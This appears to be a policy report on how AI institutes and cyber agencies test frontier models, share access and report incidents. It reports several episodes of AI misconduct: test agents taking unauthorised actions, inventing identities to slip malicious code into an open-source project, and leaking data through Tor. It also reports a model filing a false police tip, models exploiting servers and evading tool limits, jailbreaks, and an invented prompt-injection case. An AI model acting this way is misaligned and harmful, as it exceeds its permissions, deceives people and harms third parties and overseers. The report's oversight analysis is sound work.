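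Seah and colleagues were less sure how to score the results. For about half of the Intercode tasks, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. An average counts those tasks as partial successes, but an attacker who can try ten times needs only one success. They suggested that future exercises consider a measure that counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

The two models that graded the agents' behaviour also differed from human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. Institutes want to automate this grading because reading thousands of transcripts is slow, but errors at that rate could hide the failures they're looking for.

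The participants' accounts of the cybersecurity tests conflict. In the full report, Model E got worse as the testers made its output more random, while Model F was largely unaffected. AISI's summary reverses these results. The labels in the summary are probably swapped, since the full report's charts and statistical analysis agree with each other. The mistake is harmless with anonymous models, but in a real warning it could lead an agency to act on the wrong product.

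### The Mythos case

#### Who had access

Anthropic gave Mythos to more than 40 companies and organisations through Project Glasswing so they could look for flaws in their systems before attackers had a similar tool. The NSA was using the model by 21 April and CAISI was reportedly testing it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had briefed CISA but had not given it the model, even though American banks and power companies look to CISA for advice on new threats. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and Axios could not establish whether turmoil at the agency explained the delay in getting access.

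ANSSI was in a similar position. On 30 April its head, Vincent Strubel, told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath that the agency had no access to Mythos and was judging it from indirect accounts, as recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026). He saw the model more as a milestone in a predictable progression than as a break with the past. He said it could help a human attacker find and exploit flaws, but people still had to conduct the attack as a whole.

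AISI had reported more than two weeks earlier that Mythos could take over a simulated corporate network by itself. The two statements may be compatible, because that network had no defenders and the testers had given the model a way in. But ANSSI couldn't run its own test to find out how much difference a defended network would make.

The European Commission spent weeks asking Anthropic to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Officials flew to San Francisco to press the case, according to TNW. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on how to keep the access secure, and Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* adds that they were negotiating how much Anthropic could see of EU systems. An agency that uses a foreign company's model to search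 its own networks for flaws may reveal those flaws to the company.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, which AISI has already tested, and limits it to selected organisations |
| 21 April | The NSA is using the model and CAISI is reportedly testing it; CISA has no access |
| 30 April | ANSSI has no access |
| 1 June | News emerges that ENISA will get access |
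| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to selected users, and Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, to the public |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both; Anthropic shuts them down for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a small group of American defenders use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government withdraws the restrictions; Fable 5 returns worldwide the next day |
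| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA has access to Mythos 5; by then AISI has missed pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 |

#### What AISI and others measured

AISI used two kinds of capability test. In the simpler kind, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives Mythos Preview's success rate on the expert-level tasks as 73 per cent. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

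The harder test was a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to do so, in three of ten attempts. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial systems, but it got stuck in the office network, so the test didn't show how well it could attack industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three.

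These tests also show why the Network's advice on token limits needs checking for each new model. In 2025 the tested models stopped improving well before one million tokens. Mythos was still improving at 100 million, the most AISI allowed, so a test with the old limit could have made it look much less dangerous.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured in human working time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, and AISI could no longer measure them properly because Mythos completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time.

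CAISI does not appear to have published its own results on Mythos that spring. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an independent analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen tests, including AISI's, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Most of those tests measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. The evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws was weaker. Companies reported far more flaws after April, but Anthropic had also funded the search with up to $100 million of free use. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software, tried Mythos, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

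#### What the cybersecurity agencies did

In Britain the handover worked roughly as intended. AISI published its results with a recommendation to install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep good logs, and referred readers to the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme. These recommendations were familiar, but they followed from AISI's finding that Mythos could take over weakly defended networks. The two bodies had also written jointly about how defenders could prepare for frontier AI, and by May the NCSC had published advice on using AI models to find flaws.

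The other agencies had less to work with. ANSSI's head said that certification and software development should take account of AI's ability to find flaws, which would leave fewer flaws in new products but do little for old ones. CISA joined the Five Eyes warning in June. No public account shows that CAISI's findings on Mythos reached CISA through TRAINS, the taskforce the US government created for that purpose, though they may have been shared privately.

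### Official tests of later models

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI together tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it as an online service on 16 July and planned to let anyone download the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Publishing before the weights were due was useful because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

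| Model on The Last Ones | Average steps out of 32 | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not stated | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not stated | 3 |
| GLM-5.2, open weights | 11 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models, July | 28.5 | Up to 7 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The leading models were able to run code of their choice, the most serious outcome, through 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did. But its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, and it took over the simulated company network once.

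Mythos had been the first model to do that, only three months earlier. Campus Cyber had forecast in May that openly available models would match Mythos by the end of the year, so by July this forecast looked plausible, though Kimi K3 had not yet matched it. By then four publicly released models with closed weights had also completed the range, the most capable of them in six or seven of ten attempts.

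The tests have become riskier as models improve. Over the summer, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards, so the episode is limited evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. But it weakens the assumption that giving a model to a government tester is safe. Anthropic said failures in security controls had contributed, and it paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its monitoring.

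### The American restrictions of June 2026

#### The order

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to GovConWire, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The US government was worried that people could bypass the models' safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials had learned of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Before release, American officials, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking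 Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a method that worked across many kinds of request.

Anthropic's account is one-sided, and the government did not publish its evidence. Still, the dispute exposed a weakness in the interpretation step. Both sides knew that somebody had got past a safeguard, but they had no common scale for how serious that was. Anthropic later said in its announcement of Fable 5's return that it had begun developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to help companies and governments judge new jailbreaks consistently. But governments probably won't trust a scale written by developers until an institute approves it.

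AISI took part in the testing, but British users still lost access along with everyone else. Six weeks earlier, Strubel had warned the French inquiry that a foreign state could use export controls to cut off digital services. He called this a "kill switch" and said such risks were not theoretical.

#### The "trusted partners" scheme

At the Évian summit a few days later, Western allies realised that they too could lose American technology at a moment's notice, according to *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* by Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina. Several delegations raised the matter with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at the opening dinner. Their idea was to let "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the restricted models, according to diplomats quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Before the order, Anthropic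 had given organisations in more than 15 countries, including water and power suppliers, access to Mythos, so the scheme would partly have restored access that allies had lost.

The phrase next appeared in a 26 June letter from Lutnick that allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). According to DW, they were American firms, so the allies who had asked for access were not among the first partners.

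Four days later the government withdrew the controls altogether, so exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return Anthropic promised, among other things, to look for security risks, give the government more access before release and report significant jailbreaks quickly. American agencies therefore came out of the dispute with better access than before, while the allies regained access to Fable 5 without a promise that it would stay available.

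No G7 agreement on trusted partners appears to have become public since. Lifting the order removed the immediate reason for one, but the US government could issue a similar order again. Companies themselves also continued to decide access by country. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only selected American organisations could use it, and AISI did not get to test it beforehand. Anthropic said it was working to widen access. Neither side gave a public reason for leaving AISI out. Possible explanations include the unauthorised actions during the summer's tests and caution about American policy.

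ENISA received Mythos 5 about three months after the offer, along with two OpenAI models (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). It did not get version 5.1. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said how Mythos 5 was configured. The configuration matters because testing the model with its safeguards on could make it look much less capable than it is.

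### How widely to share the strongest models

The European Commission has argued for wider access. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the technology executives at Évian that the EU's use of the best models was in both sides' interest because American and European financial systems are connected. Banks on both continents also run much of the same software, so a flaw left unpatched in Frankfurt can affect New York. The gains for defenders can be large. Epoch AI reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

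The US government has been more cautious. It opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos in the spring, according to Claims Journal (2026). Its order of 12 June rested partly on the risk of "diversion", meaning that a model or its abilities could reach people the government had not approved. Anthropic takes a position in between. It chose not to release Mythos to the public and thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to the June order and wants a transparent process set out in law.

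The risk of leakage depends on what a partner receives. Project Glasswing's members use the model through Anthropic's service and do not get the weights, so a careless partner can't leak them. An intruder could misuse a partner's account, but Anthropic could detect the misuse and close the account. The list of flaws that the model finds may be harder to protect. If a national agency scans the software used in its country's hospitals, attackers who obtain the results could exploit the flaws until someone fixes them.

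These risks justify limits on who gets an unrestricted model, but they are a poor reason to exclude an ally's cybersecurity agency. Agencies such as ANSSI already handle secret information about unpatched flaws. Delay also uses up the head start that restricting a model gives defenders, which lasts only until others catch up. Judging by Kimi K3, that can take a few months, about as long as ENISA spent negotiating the terms of its access. An agreement made in advance, covering secure facilities, the configuration of the model and who may see the results, would save much of that time.

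Others want Europe to depend less on American permission to test models. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that the AI Office should be able to evaluate offensive cyber abilities itself, since an American decision can take away even a place in the queue for access overnight. An in-house team would help most with open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which anyone can download and test, but it would still need access to closed American models. The Commission said in the spring that it would use the AI Office's new powers to obtain Mythos if necessary, according to the privacy association IAPP. Those powers took effect in August, but the office began enforcement with only 36 people. The powers also apply to companies rather than governments, so if the US again prohibited exports while the EU demanded a model, the developer would have to break one government's rules to obey the other's.

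## Sharing information on incidents and vulnerabilities

A test result or an attack report is useful only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. Cybersecurity specialists distinguish vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses somebody could exploit, from incidents, which have already happened. Most legal reporting duties apply to incidents, and the procedures for reporting vulnerabilities were designed for ordinary software that a supplier can patch. If an AI safety institute finds a dangerous weakness in a model before any attacker does, often no law requires it to tell anyone.

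### The existing routes

| Route | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | Anyone who finds a flaw | The flaw and how to reproduce it | The supplier, sometimes through a national agency | No fixed limit; finders often publish after about 90 days | Voluntary |
| National response teams, under the EU's NIS 2 directive | Organisations in important sectors | Significant incidents | The national response team or authority | First warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72, final report in a month | Legal |
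| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | Flaws that attackers are exploiting; severe incidents | A national response team and ENISA | First warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72, final report later | Legal, since September 2026 |
| CISA's AI playbook | Companies and other partners | Cyber incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI | CISA | Promptly, with no deadline | Voluntary |
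| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Legal, though the code is voluntary |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Developers | Their general practices | The public, through the OECD | No deadline for individual events | Voluntary |

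Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the supplier privately and allows time for a patch before either makes the flaw public. The flaw usually gets a number in the international CVE catalogue so that everyone can identify it. An agency such as CISA or the NCSC can act as go-between if the supplier doesn't answer or if the flaw affects many suppliers.

National response teams such as CERT-FR get most of their reports from victims. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities, but only once attackers are exploiting them, and the law doesn't cover some services that run purely online.

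Under CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which came out of the agency's 2024 exercises, a company tells CISA what happened, how it noticed, which AI system was affected and what it has done so far. The company also marks how widely CISA may share the information, using a colour code from red (named recipients only) to clear (public). CISA checks the report, combines it with others and warns the partners who need to know. Much of the playbook's appeal comes from a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits over threat information they share in the prescribed way. But Congress let that law lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and then renewed it only temporarily, so companies could not be sure how long the protection would last.

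The playbook covers events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. The EU AI Act instead defines a serious incident by its harm, which can be death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice that many developers have signed gives them two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, and ten for a death. The Act has a separate reporting duty for the makers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or policing, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for those systems.

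Reporting under the Hiroshima framework is much slower, with one round in April 2025 and the next in October 2026. 春夏冬 notes that the number of Japanese companies stayed at seven, so the growth from 19 to 31 organisations came entirely from outside Japan. In the reports, companies describe how they handle incidents in general. Governments can use them to judge whether a developer has a procedure, but not as a warning of a particular incident.

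The OECD's database of AI incidents is a public record, not a reporting channel. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), for example, lists three organisations whose systems Claude models entered during tests. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case eight days after the entry's date.

### Why AI flaws fit these routes badly

These reporting routes can work when the weakness is in a product built around a model. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email with hidden instructions could make its Copilot assistant send out a customer's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. It also gave the flaw a CVE number, and the details became public in June.

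A weakness in the model itself is harder to report because there may never be a patch. Retraining a large model is expensive, can damage abilities that customers rely on, and may not stop an attacker who rephrases the request. Developers therefore tend to add a filter, which makes the attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out. In ordinary disclosure, everyone knows it is safe to publish once the patch is out. Without a patch, the finder has to choose between keeping quiet indefinitely and publishing instructions that still work.

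It can also be unclear which version of a model a report describes. A developer may change the model behind an online service without changing its name, so an agency that receives a report in March may be unable to reproduce what the finder saw in February. A model's answers also vary at random, so an attack that works three times in ten may fail both times the developer tries it.

It can also be unclear whether the model is at fault. A database that gives passwords to strangers is broken. An agent that obeys instructions on a web page is harder to classify, because its developer built it to follow instructions and may argue that the customer gave it too much access. ANSSI recorded that participants in the Paris exercise asked for clearer responsibilities on this point. Finally, the same attack often works on several companies' models. Someone who reports it to only one developer leaves the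 others exposed, but telling more developers makes a leak more likely.

### An invented case

The case below is invented, although the public bodies and laws in it are real.

An American company sells an agent called Porter, which books travel and pays invoices for 20,000 businesses in Europe and North America. Britain's AISI is testing Porter under an agreement that lets it share results within the British government but requires the company's consent to share them abroad. On a Monday, the testers find that hidden text on a hotel's website can make Porter reveal the passwords and access keys it holds. The attack works in three of ten attempts.

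| Recipient | May AISI tell them? | Must it? | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Only if the agreement says so | Agreeing that it is a flaw |
| The NCSC | Yes | No | Little, if the staff know each other |
| CAISI | With consent, or under a memorandum that covers it | No | The terms of the memorandum |
| ANSSI and other foreign cyber agencies | With consent | No | The agreement; no established contact |
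| The EU's AI Office | With consent | No | The developer's fear of a fine |
| Porter's customers | Not yet, in practice | No | A warning would also inform attackers |

AISI tells the developer that afternoon and the NCSC the next morning. The developer argues for two days about whether its customers should have given Porter those passwords, then promises a filter within two weeks and asks everyone to keep the matter quiet until then. The request is reasonable, since a public warning would show thieves how the attack works.

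The NCSC would like to warn hospitals and power companies privately, but it doesn't know which of them use Porter. Even an SBOM for AI wouldn't identify them, because it lists only a product's components. The developer has the customer list but is reluctant to share it. An NCSC official also wants to call ANSSI, because many of the customers are French. The developer's lawyers take six days to agree, and they let the official say only that some agents mishandle passwords, which ANSSI's staff already know and can't act on.

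On the second Thursday, before the filter is ready, thieves discover the same trick and use it against a freight company in Rotterdam. The company sees someone logging in with valid passwords and reports the incident to the Dutch authorities within 24 hours, as the law requires. It describes the incident as stolen passwords because it has no reason to suspect its travel agent software. The Dutch authorities now know about the suspicious logins and London knows the cause, but nothing in either report links the two.

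The Cyber Resilience Act may require the developer to report the theft within 24 hours of learning of it, if Porter counts as a product and not just an online service. Whether the theft is a serious incident under the AI Act depends on the damage and on how far the model, rather than the software around it, was responsible. Both questions could take longer than 24 hours to settle.

The first warning stalled because of the agreement and the second because the victim didn't know what had happened. The British agency needed permission to tell its Dutch counterpart what to look for. Stricter deadlines for the freight company wouldn't have helped.

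### What blocks sharing

Developers have sensible reasons to keep flaws confidential, since news of one can attract attackers, help competitors and expose an unreleased product. The institutes also have reason to be careful, because they depend on developers to give them access to models voluntarily. An institute that passes on too much may lose that access, which would leave the agencies with even less information.

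Classification causes a different problem. When a government uses secret questions to test a model for hacking ability or weapons knowledge, the answers usually become secret too. A partner who receives them normally needs the supplying country's permission to share them. The Five Eyes countries have long shared such material among themselves, but a French or Japanese official may have to wait, and the engineer who runs a hospital's network has no clearance. Intelligence services partly solve this by writing a short unclassified version that leaves out the source and the method. For a flaw in a model, that version may be too vague to use, because defenders often need to know the method to block an attack.

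Some of the agencies also collect intelligence. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which sometimes uses software flaws to spy. The British government has a process for deciding whether to tell a supplier about a flaw or keep it secret, and says its default is to disclose. The United States has a similar process. A developer could still wonder whether an agency would disclose a technique that makes a foreign ministry's AI agent reveal its passwords. ANSSI does only defensive work, so it should find it easier to reassure people that it would.

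Researchers publish their methods so that others can check the results, and their careers depend on publishing, while intelligence officers share information only with named people who need to know it. AISI employs people from both backgrounds, so those in a single meeting with the NCSC may disagree about whether publication is the purpose of the work or a leak.

Liability makes companies cautious about sharing even information that isn't secret, because a frank report can become evidence in a lawsuit or an investigation. In the United States, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission also co-chairs the task force that is now seeking information about incidents. Congressman Greg Casar has asked Anthropic for the internal rules that determine when it must report an incident to its leadership, the people affected and the government. Companies without such rules will probably ask a lawyer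 about each case, and the lawyer will usually advise them to disclose less.

### The October 2026 disclosures

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions its models had taken on real websites. The report groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a restriction to reach protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

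In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police site. It did so on 18 July while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them.

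Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Detection took 72 days and reporting took nine or ten. Most legal deadlines start at discovery, and such a deadline would have saved about a week. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes a longer gap. A model submitted one visa application to the State Department in May and 19 in August, and the department, which had not processed any of them, heard about them on 8 October.

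The existing reporting routes would have suited only some of these cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview found an injection flaw in a script on a university's server and used it to run commands. Coordinated disclosure works well for an ordinary vulnerability like this, because the owner can fix it. The police form had no such flaw, since anyone can enter false information in it. CISA's playbook also fits the visa applications poorly, because the State Department said nobody had compromised its systems. None of the cases seems to have caused the kind of harm that would make it a serious incident under EU rules, and Anthropic described the effects as minimal.

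Anthropic therefore decided for itself how to share the information. It briefed the White House, notified each agency and published a report without naming the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". Affected entities, such as a university with an open flaw in its server, should be told everything at once, but disclosure to the public can wait until the flaw is fixed.

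#### A faster case

AISI's own incident that summer shows how quickly information can be shared under better conditions. Agents in one of its tests began acting against real people and organisations on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* states that staff stopped every run within an hour. According to a reader's comment under Bruce Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), AISI promptly brought in the NCSC, the code-hosting site GitHub, the developers and CAISI.

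AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. It then published its account on 4 August, with a 35-page technical report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report.

A reader's comment is weak evidence, but it suggests that AISI and the NCSC can coordinate promptly when something goes wrong. The incident was also an easier case than Porter. AISI had caused it, so it had good reason to tell people, and the agents' activity was already visible on a public website, which left little to keep secret. AISI was much faster than Anthropic, but this was partly luck, since it had no monitoring designed to watch the test and noticed only because an agent used Tor.

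### Remedies and their costs

#### Compulsory reporting

The Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's disclosures by saying that notification and repair were "not optional" for any AI company. The administration had taken a softer line ten days earlier, when six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the same event, the vice president praised working with companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

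The task force did not define an incident, set a deadline more precise than "immediately" or mention a penalty. A visa form that a model submitted by mistake clearly counts, because *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) identifies that case as the reason for the directive. A flaw like Porter's, which nobody has yet exploited, may not count. A week later, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had begun work and was still telling companies to report. Until the task force explains what it wants, what companies send may range from everything to very little, depending on how cautious they are.

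California has a more precise but narrower rule. Since January 2026, developers of frontier models have had to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition of a critical safety incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the false police tip would almost certainly fall outside it.

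#### Protection for those who report

*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent, says the task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. If that is right, it addresses a real obstacle to reporting, but it could also let a careless company escape the consequences by reporting promptly. American aviation has a narrower rule, under which pilots who report an unintentional mistake within ten days can avoid a penalty unless they caused an accident.

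Protecting those who report incidents matters because they may otherwise be tempted to stay silent. In May 2026, Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies by guessing during a security test. Google disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal approached it, according to a news summary on Bot Mutiny. Google says the model stopped each time.

#### Common forms and rewards

In February 2025 the OECD proposed a common form for AI incidents, with 29 items, seven of them compulsory. If countries had used it, the Dutch and British reports in the Porter case would at least have shared a field for the AI system involved. The form would not have helped the freight company, which didn't know an AI system was involved.

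In 2025, NCSC and AISI researchers studying disclosure were interested in programmes that pay outsiders to report ways round a model's safeguards. Several developers run such programmes, which give outsiders a legal and paid alternative to posting a jailbreak online. But somebody has to sort through the reports, many of which will be duplicates or harmless, and a developer that can't keep up will discourage people from reporting.

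#### Finding incidents sooner

None of these measures helps if the developer hasn't noticed a problem, and searching thoroughly is a large job. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 test transcripts, which found three break-ins but missed a fourth from January. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The wider search found no further cases as serious. Smaller developers may not be able to afford such a search, and a model checking the conduct of similar models may make mistakes.

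Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, a former head of CAISI, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosure but said it underlined the need for independent verification. An outside auditor could check the company's search and its judgement about what to report. The auditor would need to read a lot of confidential material, so the company would want another secrecy agreement. That agreement should specify when the auditor may go to the authorities.

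The institutes could put a similar clause in their testing agreements. It might let them tell partner countries' cybersecurity agencies about a serious flaw after, say, seven days, or at once if there are signs that someone is exploiting it. With such a clause, the warning about Porter would have reached Rotterdam before the thieves arrived. Some developers would probably offer less access in response. The G7's digital ministers discussed sharing incident information in October but did not settle how to do it. The clause would be an easier place for the G7 to start than a new reporting system.

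## Whether AI safety and AI security belong in one institution

AI safety work deals with harm a system might cause through its own behaviour, while AI security work deals with deliberate attempts to attack or misuse the system. Governments differ on how much of each their AI institutes should do, which makes it hard to coordinate the institutes' work. During 2025 the British institute, the American institute and the International Network all dropped "safety" from their names. Most of their testing continued, but the British government ruled out a focus on bias. Governments also still disagree on whether security agencies should run the testing, share it or stay out of it.

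### Where safety and security part and where they meet

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether harm is intended. Under its definitions, safety covers unintended harm, for example from a design flaw or a badly chosen goal, while security covers deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operation.

A message sent over a noisy line illustrates why AI safety and AI security need different methods. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. If noise changes the message, the number no longer matches and the receiver notices. But somebody who changes the message on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match, so the sender also needs a secret key. Tests of AI systems have the same problem. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 ordinary conversations, a safety team might accept that rate,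 but an attacker will look for the question that produces the answer and keep asking it.

A system can therefore do well on safety and badly on security, or the reverse. A self-driving car may drive safely until a hacker takes it over, and a medical system may keep its data secure but treat some groups of patients worse than others.

Bias and unreliability can arise without an attacker, and a cybersecurity agency's usual tools do little about them. Patches and access controls won't stop a hiring tool from marking down older applicants. Loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims nobody gave it and people can't easily stop it, is harder to classify. It involves no attacker either, but the people containing the system have to isolate and watch it much as they would an intruder.

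AI safety and AI security overlap on misuse, because the user is the adversary but the outcome depends on how the model behaves. Scale AI ran about 30 frontier models on the chemistry test it wrote with the American institute. FedScoop reported that when the models identified a possible harmful use for a question, they still answered it in most scenarios.

Safety and security also overlap when attackers manipulate AI agents. Lin and colleagues treat a model's tendency to trust instructions too readily as a safety flaw, which an attacker can exploit through prompt injection. A security failure can also undermine safety, because someone who steals a model's weights can train the safeguards out of the copy, undoing much of the developer's safety work.

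Fixing a safety problem can also make a security problem worse, and vice versa. If a developer explains how its model works, researchers can find errors more easily, but so can attackers. A patch for a safety flaw may open a new route for an attack.

Official usage is looser than these definitions. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counted malicious use as a safety problem, while the British government now puts many of the same risks under security. In France, two members of INESIA describe its three missions differently. LNE lists "securing advanced models" where ANSSI lists systemic risks, though they may well mean the same work.

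### How the names and remits changed

#### The British institute, February 2025

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the word "security" reflects the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also says the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

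When the government launched the institute in November 2023, it described a much wider remit, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These accounts can all be true if the institute had never done much on bias, since the renaming would then have brought the official remit closer to the staff's existing work.

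Some of the work was new, such as that of the criminal misuse team, whose first subjects included AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that he had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

Loss of control stayed within the AI Security Institute's remit. Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the government could not afford to ignore them. The institute still describes its aim as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial", and has published large experiments on how chatbots persuade people. In November 2026 it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could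 outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). On the same day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

#### The American institute, June 2025

In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the American institute's planned new name would keep the word "safety" and that a draft announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change days later, the new name did not include "safety".

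Lutnick's reasons differed from Kyle's. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center would also assess rival countries' AI systems, including for backdoors, and resist foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome to American companies.

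The center continued to test models. A week before the announcement, Lutnick had described the need for a place to answer the question "Is this a safe model?" without regulating it, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

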